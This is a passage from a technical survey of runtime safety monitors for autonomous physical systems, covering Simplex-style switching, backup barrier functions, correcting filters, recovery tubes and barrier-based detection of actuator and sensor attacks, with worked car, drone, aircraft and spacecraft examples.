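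A longer simulation takes more computing time and gives errors in the model longer to grow. A larger backup set requires proving more in advance, for example with the sum-of-squares method of Chun and colleagues. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) offers another way to reach more states, in which one controller brings the plant to the backup set and then a second controller, which has been proven to hold it there, takes over.

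In *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, Uzun and Daş (2026) show that the length of the fallback simulation can determine whether a drone reaches its goal. Their simulated drone had to descend from 11 metres through a narrow slot to a goal at height zero, with a fallback that returns it to a hover at 12 metres. With a five-second simulation of the fallback, their standard correcting filter stopped the drone at 8.64 metres. With 7.5 seconds it stopped the drone at 5.04 metres, and with ten seconds the drone reached the goal.

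The gaps between samples matter here too. *SafeSpace* (2026) points out that a monitor that checks the path only at sampled moments tests a relaxed version of the implicit safe set.

### The Black-Box Simplex algorithm

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, allow a fallback that is sometimes wrong. Their fallback produces a plan, a finite list of inputs whose last input repeats forever. A plan is permanently safe from a given state if the plant never breaks a rule while following it, under any disturbance the model allows.

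The monitor always holds one permanently safe plan. Each control period has five steps:

1. The untrusted controller proposes one input.
2. The fallback builds a candidate plan that begins with this input and continues with inputs of its own.
3. The monitor checks the candidate by simulating it. If the plant is subject to disturbances, the monitor computes all the states that the plant could reach.
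4. If the candidate is permanently safe, the monitor stores it in place of the old plan. Otherwise it keeps the old plan.
5. The monitor sends the first input of the stored plan to the plant and deletes it from the list, unless it is the only one left.

If a candidate passes, the monitor sends the untrusted controller's input to the plant unchanged. Otherwise, it sends the next input of the last plan that passed, which starts a recovery. The monitor waits only until a time limit, so it also continues with the stored plan if either controller crashes or the check takes too long. The untrusted controller regains control as soon as a new candidate passes in time.

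Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, and the untrusted controller proposes full throttle in every 0.1-second period. The first candidate plan accelerates for one period and then brakes, and the simulated car stops 6.8 metres from the wall. The second candidate stops it 3.5 metres from the wall, and the third 0.18 metres from the wall. The fourth would hit the wall, so the monitor rejects it and brakes as the third plan prescribes. The formula h = d − v²/10 would have led to the same decisions, but this monitor does not need it.

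Safety follows by induction. Assume that the stored plan is permanently safe from the plant's state at the start of a period. The check either keeps this plan or replaces it with another that is permanently safe from the same state. The monitor then applies the first input of the chosen plan. By the definition of a permanently safe plan, the plant breaks no rule in this step, and the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the state the plant reaches. The assumption therefore holds at the start of the next period. The designer only has to supply the initial plan, such as standing still.

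This argument requires no assumptions about either controller. If the fallback is bad, the monitor rejects its candidate plans and the plant follows the last good plan to its end, so only performance suffers. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the monitor never interferes if every proposed input leaves the plant recoverable, the fallback finds a permanently safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every such plan. With disturbances, a single fixed list of inputs has to work for all of them, which is a strict requirement.

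Like other Simplex designs, this one still depends on the model, the measured state and the hardware. It also depends on the software that simulates and checks the plans, the first stored plan, and the argument that a plan's last input is safe indefinitely.

A stored list of inputs also cannot react to what happens. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 metres from a wall, and the plan is to brake at 5 m/s² for four seconds, which should stop the car, and then command zero acceleration. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car is still moving at 4 m/s after four seconds and rolls on towards the wall. A fallback that reads the speed would have kept braking and stopped the car after 50 metres. The designer can fix this example by making full braking the last input, but in general the check has to cover weaker brakes as part of the model's uncertainty.

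### Robots and aircraft with faulty controllers

Mehmood and colleagues first simulated robots that start at rest on a circle of radius 10 and have to cross to the opposite side. No two robots may come within 1.7 units of each other. Both controllers use numerical optimisation to plan ten steps ahead, with each step lasting 0.3 seconds. The untrusted controller steers the robots towards their targets, while the fallback steers them all out of the circle. Mehmood and colleagues limited the number of optimisation iterations so that the controllers would sometimes produce unsafe plans.

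In a run with seven robots, the fallback produced a plan at step 11 that would have put two of them on crossing paths. The monitor rejected it, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. In a run with 12 robots, the monitor used stored plans ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and the smallest distance between any two was 1.724.

However, the monitor's test for permanent safety can accept unsafe plans. It checks that the robots stay far enough apart during the plan and that the straight lines ahead of them do not cross when it ends. Two robots driving towards each other on parallel lines one unit apart pass the second check, even though they will come within one unit of each other. A sound final check is that the distance between every pair of robots is growing when the plan ends. At constant velocity, the squared distance between two robots is a quadratic function of time that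 curves upwards, so once it starts growing it never shrinks.

The check was fast even with uncertainty. For seven robots with 28 state variables in total, computing every reachable state took about 1.5 milliseconds with sensor errors and 2 milliseconds with disturbances at each step. This speed depends on the robots' motion being linear.

The second experiment used a detailed simulation of F-16 aircraft with 16 state variables each. The aircraft started on a large circle, and the untrusted controller flew them all straight across, which would have made them collide in the centre. The fallback consisted of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks handle two aircraft at a time, so each aircraft ran them against each of the others. In the first stored plan, all the aircraft flew in separate circles indefinitely. The monitor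 required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart, and it accepted a plan only if it ended with their wings nearly level and the distances between them all growing for several seconds.

| Aircraft | Diameter of the circle (feet) | Smallest distance with the networks alone (feet) | Smallest distance with the monitor (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 | 175 | 1,602 |
| 4 | 70,000 | 5,342 | 1,600 |
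| 15 | 90,000 | collision | 1,500.5 |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but diverted the aircraft much further than necessary. With seven, they let aircraft come within 277 feet of each other. The monitor prevented collisions among the seven aircraft when the required distance was set to 1,500, 1,000 or 500 feet, and this distance could be changed without retraining the networks.

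Computing time could be a problem for the largest group, which has 15 aircraft. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. At that rate, one processor could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for all 15 in the two seconds between decisions, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. A real monitor would need a faster or parallel simulation. Otherwise the checks would keep running out of time, and the aircraft would stay on their first plan and circle indefinitely.

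### Searching for the latest safe switch

In Black-Box Simplex, the untrusted controller determines only the first input of each plan. *gatekeeper* (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2022) lets it determine a longer stretch. The monitor takes the path that the untrusted planner proposes for the next few seconds and tries different times for switching from it to the fallback. If it finds a combined path that is safe and ends in the backup set, it commits to that path. A tracking controller follows the committed path until the monitor finds a new one.

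In one example, a drone traces the edge of a wildfire using a camera that sees only part of the fire. The fallback flies directly away from the fire faster than the fire can spread, so the backup set moves outwards over time. The guarantee requires a known maximum rate of spread. It also requires that once the drone's perception system has classified a place as safe at a future time, it never reverses that classification.

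Kim and colleagues compared gatekeeper with Model Predictive Shielding, which tests only a switch to the fallback after one control period. In one simulation, a robot had to pass through a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor came through repeatedly at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback drove the robot into a side pocket, or kept it at the goal after it arrived. With Model Predictive Shielding, the robot kept returning to the pocket. With gatekeeper, it let the obstacle pass, left the pocket once gatekeeper had found a later switch that was safe, and reached the goal. The table gives averages over five trials and includes a second task, in which a car had to pass another vehicle on a motorway.

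| | Model Predictive Shielding | gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor: time under the untrusted controller | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Corridor: computing time per decision (ms) | 1.31 | 10.86 |
| Motorway: time under the untrusted controller | 67.5% | 100% |
| Motorway: computing time per decision (ms) | 2.64 | 3.63 |

Testing the switching times in parallel reduced gatekeeper's computing time in the corridor to 1.30 milliseconds.

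Switching later can be safe even when switching immediately is not, so the monitor has to follow the committed path until the planned switch. The pseudocode of Kim and colleagues calls the untrusted controller again in each period instead of storing that path, and counts down the time for which the last search found the controller safe. This works if the controller does exactly what the simulation predicted, but a retrained or compromised network could do something else when the fallback can no longer help. Agrawal and colleagues store the path, so their monitor does not depend on the controller repeating its predicted actions.

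*Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) also has the monitor calculate an upper limit on the performance it gives up. The committed path matches the desired one until the switch, so the performance lost relative to the best safe path is at most the loss from deviating after the switch. In the paper's simulation, three aircraft flew in formation past 24 danger zones. The fallback was to join the leader's path, which a planner had computed beforehand in about 13 seconds. Computing all three flights took 3.61 seconds with gatekeeper, 9.49 with a correcting filter and 302.65 with full trajectory optimisation, and only gatekeeper avoided every zone. The filter used functions that might not have been valid barrier functions under the aircraft's input limits, so its failure is weak evidence about filters that have valid ones. The fallback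 is guaranteed safe only until the leader's path ends, because these aircraft cannot stop. To make the guarantee permanent, the path would have to end in something like a holding circle.

That simulation ignored collisions between the aircraft. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) adds collision avoidance by having all vehicles share their committed paths. Each vehicle treats the others as obstacles with known motion, and the vehicles update their paths one at a time. This requires communication without delay. No collisions occurred in 100 simulated trials. A test with real quadcopters showed that they could fly paths computed beforehand, but it did not test the monitor in flight.

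*A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) applies the method to drones with unknown air drag. The drone may fly manoeuvres that help it measure the drag, but only if it can still recover safely from them.

### Enlarging the safe region and repairing the fallback

The monitors described above repeat similar simulations. Uzun and Daş instead store the results of earlier simulations as a chain of small balls in the state space. From every state in one ball, the fallback carries the plant into the next, and the last ball lies inside the backup set or an older ball. A later simulation may then end in any stored ball. In the drone example, three such additions lowered the height at which the drone could hover safely from 8.64 metres to 5.33, then 2.36, then −0.49. The drone reached its goal with a five-second simulation instead of a ten-second one. The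 6,229 stored balls added at most 0.5 milliseconds to each step, while the shorter simulation saved about 1.3 milliseconds.

In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) enlarge the safe region and also change the fallback. They start with a small region that they have verified before operation. When the untrusted controller proposes an input that would take the plant out of this region, the monitor computes where the fallback would take the plant next, starting from a box around the new state to cover similar states as well. If all paths avoid unsafe states and either return to the known region or stay within a newly computed one, the monitor adds the new states to the region.

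If the fallback fails the run-time check, a repair procedure searches for a patch, a short sequence of inputs that brings the plant back to the known region. In a small example, a variable must stay between −3 and 8, and the first verification gives a known region of −1 to 2. The monitor then extends this region up to 4. From 6, the original fallback would let the variable rise past 8, but a patch of two "down" inputs brings it back to 4. After another repair, the region reaches 8.

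Both changes preserve the guarantee because every new state leads to a state in the enlarged region without breaking a rule on the way, and the old states still have a safe continuation. It follows by induction over the control periods that the plant never leaves the enlarged region under the repaired fallback.

The method also handles rules with deadlines. In a simulation of two connected water tanks, the second tank had to be refilled to 0.3 metres within 30 time units whenever its level fell below 0.12 metres. One untrusted controller never added water, so the fallback took over at the last moment when it could still meet the deadline.

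Maderbacher and colleagues also simulated a car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks. The fallback steers the car to the centre line, turns it parallel to the road and stops. The monitor had to enlarge the region often in the first lap, but later only about 40 times per lap. The size of the box around each new state involves a compromise, as a test over 15,000 control periods without an initial safe region showed:

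| Size of the box | Successful enlargements | Fallback interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,945 | 123 |
| 0.5 | 1,329 | 142 |
| 0.75 | 1,133 | 189 |
| 1.0 | 803 | 268 |

A larger box covers more states at once but is more likely to contain a state from which the fallback fails. Even with the largest box, the fallback intervened in fewer than 2% of the periods.

These results come from a car that can change its speed instantly, so its stopping distance is zero and the main difficulty of approaching the wall disappears. The experiment shows that the region can adapt to a particular untrusted controller, but a real racing car would need a model with acceleration and more state variables, which would make every check slower.

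On a desktop computer, the initial verification took about 20 minutes, an ordinary check about 10 milliseconds and an enlargement less than a second. If a second is too long, the monitor can switch to the fallback at once and verify the new states later. Repair takes much longer. Simulating ten laps with repairs took four hours on the Spielberg track and 18 hours on the Silverstone track. Maderbacher and colleagues therefore recommend repairing the fallback in a simulator before using it on the real plant.

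## Giving control back, and switching compared with correcting the input

After switching to the fallback, a monitor needs a rule for when to give control back. An unlatched monitor does so as soon as the switching condition is false again. In Black-Box Simplex, for example, the untrusted controller regains control whenever a new plan passes the check. A latched monitor keeps the fallback in control until a separate return condition is true. Hobbs and colleagues give several examples of return conditions: the fallback has acted for a fixed time, the plant has reached a particular configuration, or a human operator has looked into the problem and released control. The F-16's ground-avoidance system latches briefly, holding its pull-up until the aircraft is on a course that clears the ground.

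In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) propose combining an unlatched monitor for everyday corrections with a latched fallback. The fallback takes over if the unlatched monitor is insufficient, if a fault undermines that monitor's guarantee, or if an operator wants to pause and investigate. A last layer is meant only to prevent total loss, for example by turning a spacecraft's solar panels to the Sun and its antenna to the Earth.

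Unlatched switching can cause chatter, in which control jumps back and forth between the two controllers. Hobbs and colleagues warn that chatter can wear out actuators, interrupt on-board components and make a car unpleasant to ride in. Rapid switching can also destabilise a plant that either controller alone would stabilise, which Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026) describe as a well-known danger in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*.

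Switching between two controllers can make the state grow without bound, even when either controller alone would bring it to zero. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, x and y. At each step, controller A replaces x with 2y and y with 0, while controller B replaces y with 2x and x with 0. Either controller alone brings every state to zero within two steps. But if they alternate, starting with A from x = 0 and y = 1, the state becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and keeps doubling.

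Chatter cannot make the plant leave its safe set if the monitor tests every proposed input, because the safety theorem holds for any pattern of switches. However, the plant may still swing back and forth inside the safe set without doing any useful work.

### The microgrid's return condition, tried on the car

Damare and colleagues give control back in their microgrid when

h ≥ mη|dh/dt|,

where η is the control period and m is a number of periods greater than one. If h kept changing at its present rate, it would stay non-negative for at least m periods. The plant must also be far enough inside the box of admissible states to remain there for m periods at the worst possible rates. Damare and colleagues call the condition a heuristic and write that it does not affect safety.

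Returning control as soon as the condition holds works badly for the car approaching the wall. Suppose the untrusted controller keeps proposing full throttle, and the fallback takes over at 20 m/s with h = 1.2 m. Full braking holds h constant, so dh/dt = 0 and the condition becomes 1.2 ≥ 0. It therefore holds after a single period of braking, and control starts to alternate between the two controllers.

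This alternation is dangerous under the published decision logic, which applies the switching condition only when the untrusted controller is already in control. The logic therefore doesn't test that controller's first input after control returns to it. The car is now travelling at 19.5 m/s, and a tenth of a second at full throttle lowers h by 3.14 metres, to −1.94. The fallback then takes over again, but too late, and the car hits the wall at 4.4 m/s. Testing that first input as well, as the safety theorem requires, fixes the problem.

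With that repair, the monitor rejects full throttle until the car has slowed to 7 m/s. It then accepts one period of throttle, which uses up all but 6 centimetres of the reserve, and the fallback has to brake the car almost to a standstill. The return condition is true throughout, so it does not affect this behaviour.

A better version uses the fastest rate at which the untrusted controller could lower h. At full throttle, h falls at a rate of 1.6v, so if mη is one second, the condition becomes h ≥ 1.6v. If the car switched to the fallback at h = 1.2 m, the untrusted controller then gets control back only once the speed drops to 0.75 m/s. Because the car speeds up, full throttle from that speed would still use up the reserve in half a second instead of one.

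Damare and colleagues mention a stricter variant that takes the largest rate over the whole admissible region, but warn that it may keep the fallback in control for longer than desired. For a car with a top speed of 20 m/s, this variant would require h ≥ 32 m, so the fallback would never give back control of a car standing 1.2 metres from the wall.

### Hysteresis and dwell times

Hysteresis means using a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it away. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, a fallback with a Lyapunov function V and safe set V ≤ c gives control back only when V has fallen to a chosen fraction of c. If V falls by at least 6.2% in each 20-millisecond period, as in the earlier example of a one-second recovery deadline, and the fraction is one half, the fallback returns control after at most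 11 periods, or 0.22 seconds.

Hysteresis works only if the fallback raises h. The car's fallback only keeps h from falling, so a monitor that switches at h = 3 and returns control at h = 6 would leave the car standing near the wall indefinitely. The designer can add a fallback manoeuvre that backs the car away from the wall, return control at low speed, or let a person decide when to return it.

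A minimum dwell time keeps the plant under one controller for at least a set period. In the example with x and y, two steps are enough to remove the instability. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses an average dwell time to decide when the untrusted controller may return, which allows some quick switches as long as the average interval is long enough. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) explains that a short dwell time allows frequent switching and possibly instability, while a long one makes the system slow to respond. Chekan and colleagues point out that calculating a suitable value usually requires a full model of the plant under each controller.

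A safety monitor can safely impose a minimum time in control only on the fallback. The fallback can keep the plant safe for as long as it stays in control, so keeping it there longer reduces performance but not safety. If the untrusted controller were also guaranteed a minimum time, the monitor could not intervene during that time.

The clock can also measure how long the danger has been over. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) studies robots that choose among controllers through a hierarchy of conditions. It replaces the condition "the risk is acceptable" with "the risk has been acceptable for T seconds." This moves some states from the data-driven controller to the risk-reducing one, but the two together still cover the same states, so the original proof that the robot reaches its goal remains valid.

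### Correcting the proposed input

A correcting filter avoids the jump between controllers altogether. In each period it looks for the input closest to the proposed one that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. This condition, a special case of the one already given for correcting filters, lets h shrink by at most a fixed proportion per second, so h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt) and never becomes negative.

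The calculation is simple when the input u affects the plant's motion linearly, so that dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. By the chain rule, dh/dt = p + q · u, with p = ∇h · f and q = ∇h · g. The permitted inputs then lie on one side of a flat surface. If the proposed input u₀ lies on the wrong side, the closest permitted one is directly opposite it on the surface:

u = u₀ + q(−αh − p − q · u₀)/‖q‖².

When the input has limits or there are several barrier functions, the filter has to solve a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance subject to linear constraints.

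For the car, dh/dt = −v(1 + a/5), so the condition limits the acceleration to

a ≤ 5(αh/v − 1).

Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s, α is 1 per second, and the untrusted controller proposes full throttle. The filter begins to limit the throttle at h = 32 m, a gap of 72 metres. A switching monitor with a control period of 0.1 seconds waits until h = 3.2 m and then brakes fully. The table compares the accelerations the two designs apply.

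| h (m) | Gap to the wall (m) | Correcting filter (m/s²) | Switching monitor (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | +3 | +3 |
| 32 | 72 | +3 | +3 |
| 20 | 60 | 0 | +3 |
| 10 | 50 | −2.5 | +3 |
| 3.2 | 43.2 | −4.2 | −5 |
| 0 | 40 | −5 | −5 |

The constant α determines how early the filter acts. With α at 10 per second, the filter would not limit full throttle until h = 3.2 m, almost exactly where the switching monitor acts. A digital filter cannot use a much larger α, because it holds each input for a whole control period T. If αT exceeds one, the filter can accept an input that takes h below zero before its next decision.

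A small α makes the filter interfere with good driving. In the earlier example, the controller brakes at a comfortable 2 m/s² to halt one metre from the wall, so h = 1 + 0.15v² and dh/dt = −0.6v. The filter does not intervene during this stop if α is at least 0.78 per second. With α = 0.5, it would make the car brake harder as it slows from about 7 to 1 m/s, although the car is in no danger.

The filter must always have at least one permitted input. For the car, full braking meets the condition wherever h ≥ 0. For other plants, the designer has to prove that such an input exists at every state in the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues note that a filter with an explicit formula for h does not need a fallback controller, unlike the other designs they compare. They still recommend having one ready in case the filter finds no solution.

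If h has no formula, a filter can use the simulated recovery path, like the monitors that check recovery plans at run time. It sets one constraint for each sampled point on the path and another for the end, which must lie in the backup set. Each constraint has to predict how the simulated point would move if the present input changed. The filter therefore computes a sensitivity matrix Q along with the path. Q starts as the identity matrix and follows

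dQ/dτ = JQ,

where J contains the slopes of the plant's motion under the fallback. A plant with six states needs 36 additional equations for this. The fallback's control law also has to be smooth, so designers replace hard input limits with gradual ones. These are the backup barrier filters whose robust versions appeared earlier.

### What speaks for each design

A switching monitor is easier to build and explain than a filter that corrects the input. It does not need derivatives of the plant's motion, and after a switch the plant carries out a manoeuvre that engineers have tested and operators may recognise. It also suits on-off actuators, which accept no intermediate input. Filters take more work, especially those that simulate a recovery. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes them as difficult to program by hand, and the programme's team wrote a Python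 framework for building them.

A filter changes the input gradually and takes away no more control than its condition requires. If the untrusted controller is sensible in every respect except one, the plant keeps most of that controller's benefit. For example, a filter can limit the speed of an aircraft that flies slightly too fast and let it keep turning towards its destination, whereas a switching monitor would replace the turn as well.

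However, the closest input is not always the best one. The filter measures closeness as a squared difference between inputs, so the result depends on how the designer weighs a degree of steering against a unit of braking. The untrusted controller also continues to influence the car for as long as it runs. If it keeps outputting full throttle, the filtered car creeps towards the wall and is still moving at about 10 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres away. A latched fallback would have stopped the car and kept it stopped, which is preferable if the controller is faulty or under an attacker's control.

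### Spacecraft docking

Dunlap and colleagues compared switching to a fallback with filtering the input in simulations of a 12-kilogram spacecraft approaching another. The speed limit fell as the spacecraft got closer, reaching 0.2 m/s at docking, and the speed along each axis had to stay below 10 m/s. The spacecraft started almost ten kilometres away under an aggressive controller that did not account for either limit. They tested a switch and a filter that used an explicit safe set, and a switch and a filter that simulated a fallback for five seconds.

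The unmonitored controller broke the speed rules, while all four monitors kept the spacecraft within them. The explicit switch let it run along the boundary. Both filters acted earlier and looked nearly identical. The switch that simulated a recovery chattered. The average computing times over 100 simulations, relative to the fastest, were:

| Safe set | Switching monitor | Correcting filter |
|---|---|---|
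| Explicit formula | 1.00 | 3.25 |
| Simulated fallback | 11.31 | 13.33 |

Simulating the fallback takes far more computation than solving the filter's optimisation problem. Dunlap and colleagues recommend an explicit safe set when the designer can find one. They recommend switches for slow processors and very fast simulations, and filters for physical tests and operation when the computer can handle them.

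The comparison is weaker evidence about chatter than it seems. The explicit switch substituted the input that holds the spacecraft exactly on the boundary, rather than using an independent fallback, so it behaved much like a filter that acts at the last moment. The only switch between two independent controllers did chatter, but it had no hysteresis or minimum dwell time. The result is therefore evidence against unlatched switching, a problem the remedies above may be able to fix.

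The proofs behind the monitors also have gaps. The fallback is supposed to steer the spacecraft onto a closed orbit around its target, but the thrusters can change the speed along an axis by only about 0.4 m/s in five seconds, so a simulation that short rarely reaches the orbit. The proof for the explicit speed limit compares a force with an acceleration without dividing by the mass. It requires an acceleration of 0.29 m/s², but one newton of thrust on 12 kilograms gives only 0.083 m/s². The separate limit of 10 m/s per axis rules out the worst case in that proof, so the spacecraft may still be able to obey the explicit limit, but the published proof doesn't establish that it can.

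### Recovery tubes

Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues make a stronger case for switching in *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (November 2026). They argue that robots perform best near their physical limits, for example when a car's tyres are about to slide, and that models are least accurate there. A filter needs a good model near the boundary and pushes the robot away from the boundary. They propose letting the untrusted controller run unchanged and certifying only that a trusted recovery controller can take over.

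Their certificate is a tube around a reference path that the recovery controller itself can follow. Let L be the plant's distance from the reference, measured with a suitable weighting of the state variables. Under the recovery controller, L must shrink at a rate γ or faster:

L(t) ≤ e^(−γt) L(0).

The tube contains all states with L ≤ r. The designer checks in advance that none of these states breaks a safety rule and that the recovery controller stays within its input limits throughout the tube. A disturbance that can increase L by at most δ per second cannot push the plant out of the tube if δ ≤ γr, because at the edge the recovery controller reduces L by at least δ per second. In the long run, L settles at δ/γ or less.

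In the terms used so far, r − L is a barrier function, and the tube is forward invariant under the fallback. The paper's title therefore overstates the contrast. Simplex designs have always required only that the fallback keep the system inside the safe set, and Berrueta and colleagues acknowledge that they share this premise. Their certificate adds a speed of recovery, a margin against disturbances and a safe set that can move with time. It also requires more of the fallback. Full braking does not qualify, because the difference between two cars' speeds never shrinks when they brake equally hard. The fallback would have to follow a gentler braking path and keep some force in reserve for corrections.

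**Choosing the moment to switch.** The monitor predicts the path under the untrusted controller and finds the time at which it would first leave the tube. Any earlier switch is safe. A later one is not allowed even if the predicted path re-enters the tube, since the plant would have been without a certificate in between. Among the safe times, the monitor picks the one with the lowest cost. With V = L²/2, the cost at time τ is the sum of

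- V at the moment of the switch;
- V after a short spell of recovery, minus V after an equally long spell under the untrusted controller;
- a penalty for the jump in the input.

A poor choice makes the handover rougher, but it cannot make it unsafe.

The prediction may be wrong, so the monitor also checks the measured state at every update. If T is the time to the next check and M bounds the second derivative of V under the untrusted controller, that controller may continue when

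V + T dV/dt + MT²/2 ≤ r²/2.

This has the same form as the Barrier-based Simplex condition with a prediction of degree one. It also weakens the claim that the untrusted controller needs no model, because dV/dt and M both describe the plant's motion under that controller.

The paper includes a method for enlarging tubes. Each step bends the coordinates slightly, solves a convex optimisation problem for a larger tube, and accepts the result only if the whole boundary passes a check. In an example with two states, the final tube covered 82.9% of the viability kernel. It was 31.7% larger than the safe set of a backup barrier filter that simulated 1.25 seconds ahead, but the filter could match the tube's size by simulating 2.29 seconds ahead. Bending the coordinates made the tube only 4.7% larger than the best ellipse in the original coordinates.

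In 20 simulated trials, a quadrotor had to fly 12 metres past an obstacle of uncertain size in gusty wind. The obstacle's half-widths were between 0.66 and 0.80 metres. The untrusted controller followed a fast path planned for a ball of radius only 0.30 metres, and the recovery controller followed a detour around the largest possible obstacle.

| Monitor | Safe arrivals | Average time (s) | Average path (m) | Average smallest clearance (m) |
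|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier filter | 0 of 20 | – | – | – |
| Backup barrier filter | 20 of 20 | 6.72 | 13.40 | 0.227 |
| Recovery tube | 20 of 20 | 5.21 | 12.34 | 0.146 |

With the recovery tube, the quadrotor arrived 22.5% sooner on average than with the backup filter. In seven trials it reached the edge of the tube before the planned switch, and the monitor successfully switched there. The quadrotor never left the tube, although some gusts were stronger than the theorem allows.

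Berrueta and colleagues gave the standard filter only the 0.30-metre ball to avoid, so it enforced the wrong rule, and we can learn little about filters from its collisions. The comparison with the backup filter is fairer, because that filter was given the largest possible obstacle and used the same two controllers.

Even there, it is unclear why the switch saved time. The tube allowed the quadrotor to deviate from the detour by at most 8 centimetres. The fast path led into the obstacle, so the switch must have come before the two paths separated, and the recovery controller must have flown the rest. Much of the gain may therefore come from following one good detour instead of a blend of two controllers' commands. A run with the recovery controller alone would have shown whether it does, but the comparison does not include one.

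Berrueta and colleagues then ran the monitor on a full-size autonomous IndyNXT racecar at Putnam Park Road Course, at up to 20 m/s on a wet track. The untrusted planner followed an aggressive racing line and the recovery planner a conservative one. Both planned five seconds ahead and updated their plans about ten times a second. The tube allowed the car to be up to 1.41 metres from the conservative line if it was not drifting sideways relative to that line, or to drift at up to 0.82 m/s if it was exactly on the line. A handover took about half a second, so the monitor estimated where the car would be afterwards.

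The monitor triggered eight recoveries in 30 minutes. In one of them, it predicted a violation 1.68 seconds ahead and scheduled the switch for 0.93 seconds before the predicted violation. The sum of the error in metres and its rate of change in metres per second was between 0.25 and 0.80 just before the switches, with a median of 0.38, and was always below 0.09 after recovery.

This is rare evidence from a large, fast machine in bad conditions. It shows that the scheduling works in real time and that the recovery controller brought the car back each time. It is less certain that the car needed the intervention, because at the median error it had used at most 22% of the tube's limit on V, and no run without the monitor shows what would have happened. The onboard calculations also simplify the theory, and the guarantee depends on the recovery controller shrinking the error on a wet track as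 predicted.

### The case against filters, weighed

Berrueta and colleagues are right that a filter has a drawback whenever its condition is active. The car with α = 1 starts to lose acceleration 29 metres before a switching monitor would act. They also have a point that a filter has to predict the effect of every corrected input near the boundary, including untried ones, while a switching monitor relies mainly on its model of one recovery manoeuvre, which engineers can practise and measure.

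The description of filters as certifying the deployed controller is less convincing. A filter accepts proposals from any controller, just like a switching monitor, and its proof does not change when engineers retrain the network. Designers can also reduce the performance lost to filtering by choosing a larger α. Switching loses performance too, from when the untrusted controller loses control until it gets control back.

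The theory behind the recovery-tube design covers a single switch, after which the recovery controller stays in charge. Berrueta and colleagues leave a certified way of handing control back for future work. The racecar recovered eight times, so the aggressive planner must have regained control at least seven times, but the paper gives no rule for returning control.

Hysteresis would be a natural choice, because L shrinks at a known rate. If the monitor waited until L had fallen to half the tube's radius before returning control, the fallback would keep control for at most 0.69/γ seconds without disturbances. For the quadrotor, γ is 0.14 per second, so this limit is about five seconds, nearly as long as the flight. A robot that often works near its limits would need a much faster recovery, or a filter for small corrections with a latched fallback behind it, as Dunlap and colleagues propose.

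## Detecting attacks on actuators and sensors and recovering from them

The monitors described so far protect the plant from an untrusted controller that proposes bad inputs. They assume that the approved input reaches the actuators and that the sensors measure the true state. An attacker can break the first assumption by sending false commands to a motor after the monitor has approved an input, and the second by falsifying the measurements the monitor uses to compute h.

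An attack is harder to handle than a fault because someone chooses it. Fault-tolerant control usually assumes that certain actuators have failed and controls the plant with the rest. Under an attack, the remaining actuators must keep the plant safe whatever signal the attacker sends to the others. Many detectors compare measurements with a model's predictions and raise an alarm when the difference, called the residual, grows large. *Sampling based Computation of Viability Domain to Prevent Safety Violations by Attackers* (2021) points out that an attacker can generally evade these detectors by keeping the plant close enough to its expected behaviour. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) describes this weakness in drones, where a sudden false offset in a sensor produces a large residual at once, but a slowly growing offset can go unnoticed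 for a long time.

With a barrier function, the monitor can check whether the plant is approaching the edge of its safe set too fast, instead of looking for unusual behaviour. It then raises an alarm when an attack drives a drone into the ground, even if the descent looks like normal flight, but not when an attack only makes the drone wobble in mid-air.

### Measuring how fast h falls

Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas built a detector and a recovery method on this idea in *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees* (2022). They divide the plant's inputs into vulnerable ones, which an attacker can set to any value within the actuators' limits, and secure ones, which an attacker cannot change. The designer has to know which inputs are vulnerable. After an alarm, a fallback recovery law takes over, using only the secure inputs.

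Suppose an attacker can take over the throttle of the car approaching the wall, but not its brakes. If the effects of full throttle (3 m/s²) and full braking (5 m/s²) simply add up, the brakes can still slow the car at 2 m/s², and the barrier function becomes

h(d, v) = d − v²/4.

At 20 m/s, the car needs a gap of 100 metres if someone can tamper with the throttle, compared with 40 metres otherwise. When the car accelerates at a, the barrier function h changes at the rate −v(1 + a/2).

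The monitor cannot calculate this rate from the input it sent, because the attacker may have replaced that input. It can estimate the rate from two measurements taken τ seconds apart:

r(t) = [h(x(t)) − h(x(t − τ))]/τ.

The estimate r is an average over the last τ seconds, so it can differ from the present rate. If the second derivative of h never exceeds η in size, Taylor's theorem limits the difference to ητ/2. The simplest version of the detector raises an alarm when the plant is on the boundary h = 0 and

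r < ητ/2.

Garg and colleagues prove that this test has no false negatives. If h is falling at the boundary, then dh/dt < 0. Since r exceeds dh/dt by at most ητ/2, r must be below ητ/2, and the detector raises the alarm. The detector can also raise false alarms, because r may be below ητ/2 while h is constant or slowly rising.

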